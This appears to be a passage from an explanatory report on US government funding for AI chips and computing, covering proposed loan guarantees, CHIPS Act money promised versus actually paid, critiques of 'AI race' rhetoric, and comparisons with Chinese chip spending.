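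Government loan guarantees for AI companies would be riskier still. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" could make it easier to borrow for chips. Within hours she said OpenAI wasn't seeking one, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. AI companies would be most likely to default when demand for AI fell, and taxpayers would lose the most then because the data centres would also have lost value. A guarantee can still look cheap when a government grants it, because the government pays only if the borrower defaults.

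### Money promised and money paid

Announcements make public spending look larger than it is. An agency can promise money in a letter of intent, but it can only spend what Congress has appropriated.

| Programme | Promised or requested | Appropriated | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act factories | $31.7 billion in grants by July 2026 | $39 billion | $13.1 billion by April 2026 |
| CHIPS Act research at Commerce | about $4.2 billion in new awards and plans | $11 billion | $0.5 billion by mid-2026 |
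| AI computing part of that research | $874 million | From the $11 billion | None reported |
| Intelligence agencies' chips | $9 billion | Not yet approved in May 2026 | Unknown, with $0.8 billion being moved from other budgets |

Intel received $7.9 billion of the $13.1 billion paid for factories, mostly after Commerce dropped Intel's remaining milestones in exchange for shares. Nearly 70% of research spending went to the government's own laboratory work, and companies and universities with research awards had received only $16 million.

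### Whether "AI race" language protects weak projects

Critics say talk of an AI race with China makes public money too easy to get. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that such talk helps those companies resist regulation and win government support. If losing the race would be a disaster, almost any project that might help looks worth its cost, and asking for evidence looks like causing delay. DARPA's Robert Cooper invoked competition with Japan in much the same way in 1983, although he thought Japan's researchers were far behind.

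GAO's findings partly support the critics. Commerce cancelled the earlier research programme before it had a detailed plan for replacing it, losing at least two years of planning and incurring $64 million in closing costs. It also hasn't explained how its first new awards fit the programmes that the law requires. Other research may be losing funding too. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the White House's senior science adviser expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

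Comparisons with Chinese spending can also mislead. Oxman (2026), testifying for the technology industry before a House subcommittee, said that China plans to invest $142 billion in chips, $67 billion more than the CHIPS Act provides. That puts American support at $75 billion, but if the tax credit costs even half of the possible $224 billion, the total with grants and research money is about $164 billion. The Chinese figure may also be too low if it leaves out spending by cities and provinces.

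In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, Cytera (2026) defends the new awards. He argues that the United States will never make all its own chips and should spend money on bottlenecks in AI computing instead of copying Taiwan's foundries. He also thinks small companies can use modest public funding to attract private investors, who would carry most of the risk.

Cytera is right that links, memory and packaging matter, and about two-thirds of the $874 million would go to companies much smaller than GlobalFoundries. But he doesn't show that these companies needed public money during an investment boom in AI hardware. When Commerce funds factories for chipmaking materials and equipment, one of its criteria is whether a project could go ahead in the United States without help. If it published the same assessment for each research award, outsiders could judge whether the money had paid for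 research that investors wouldn't have funded.
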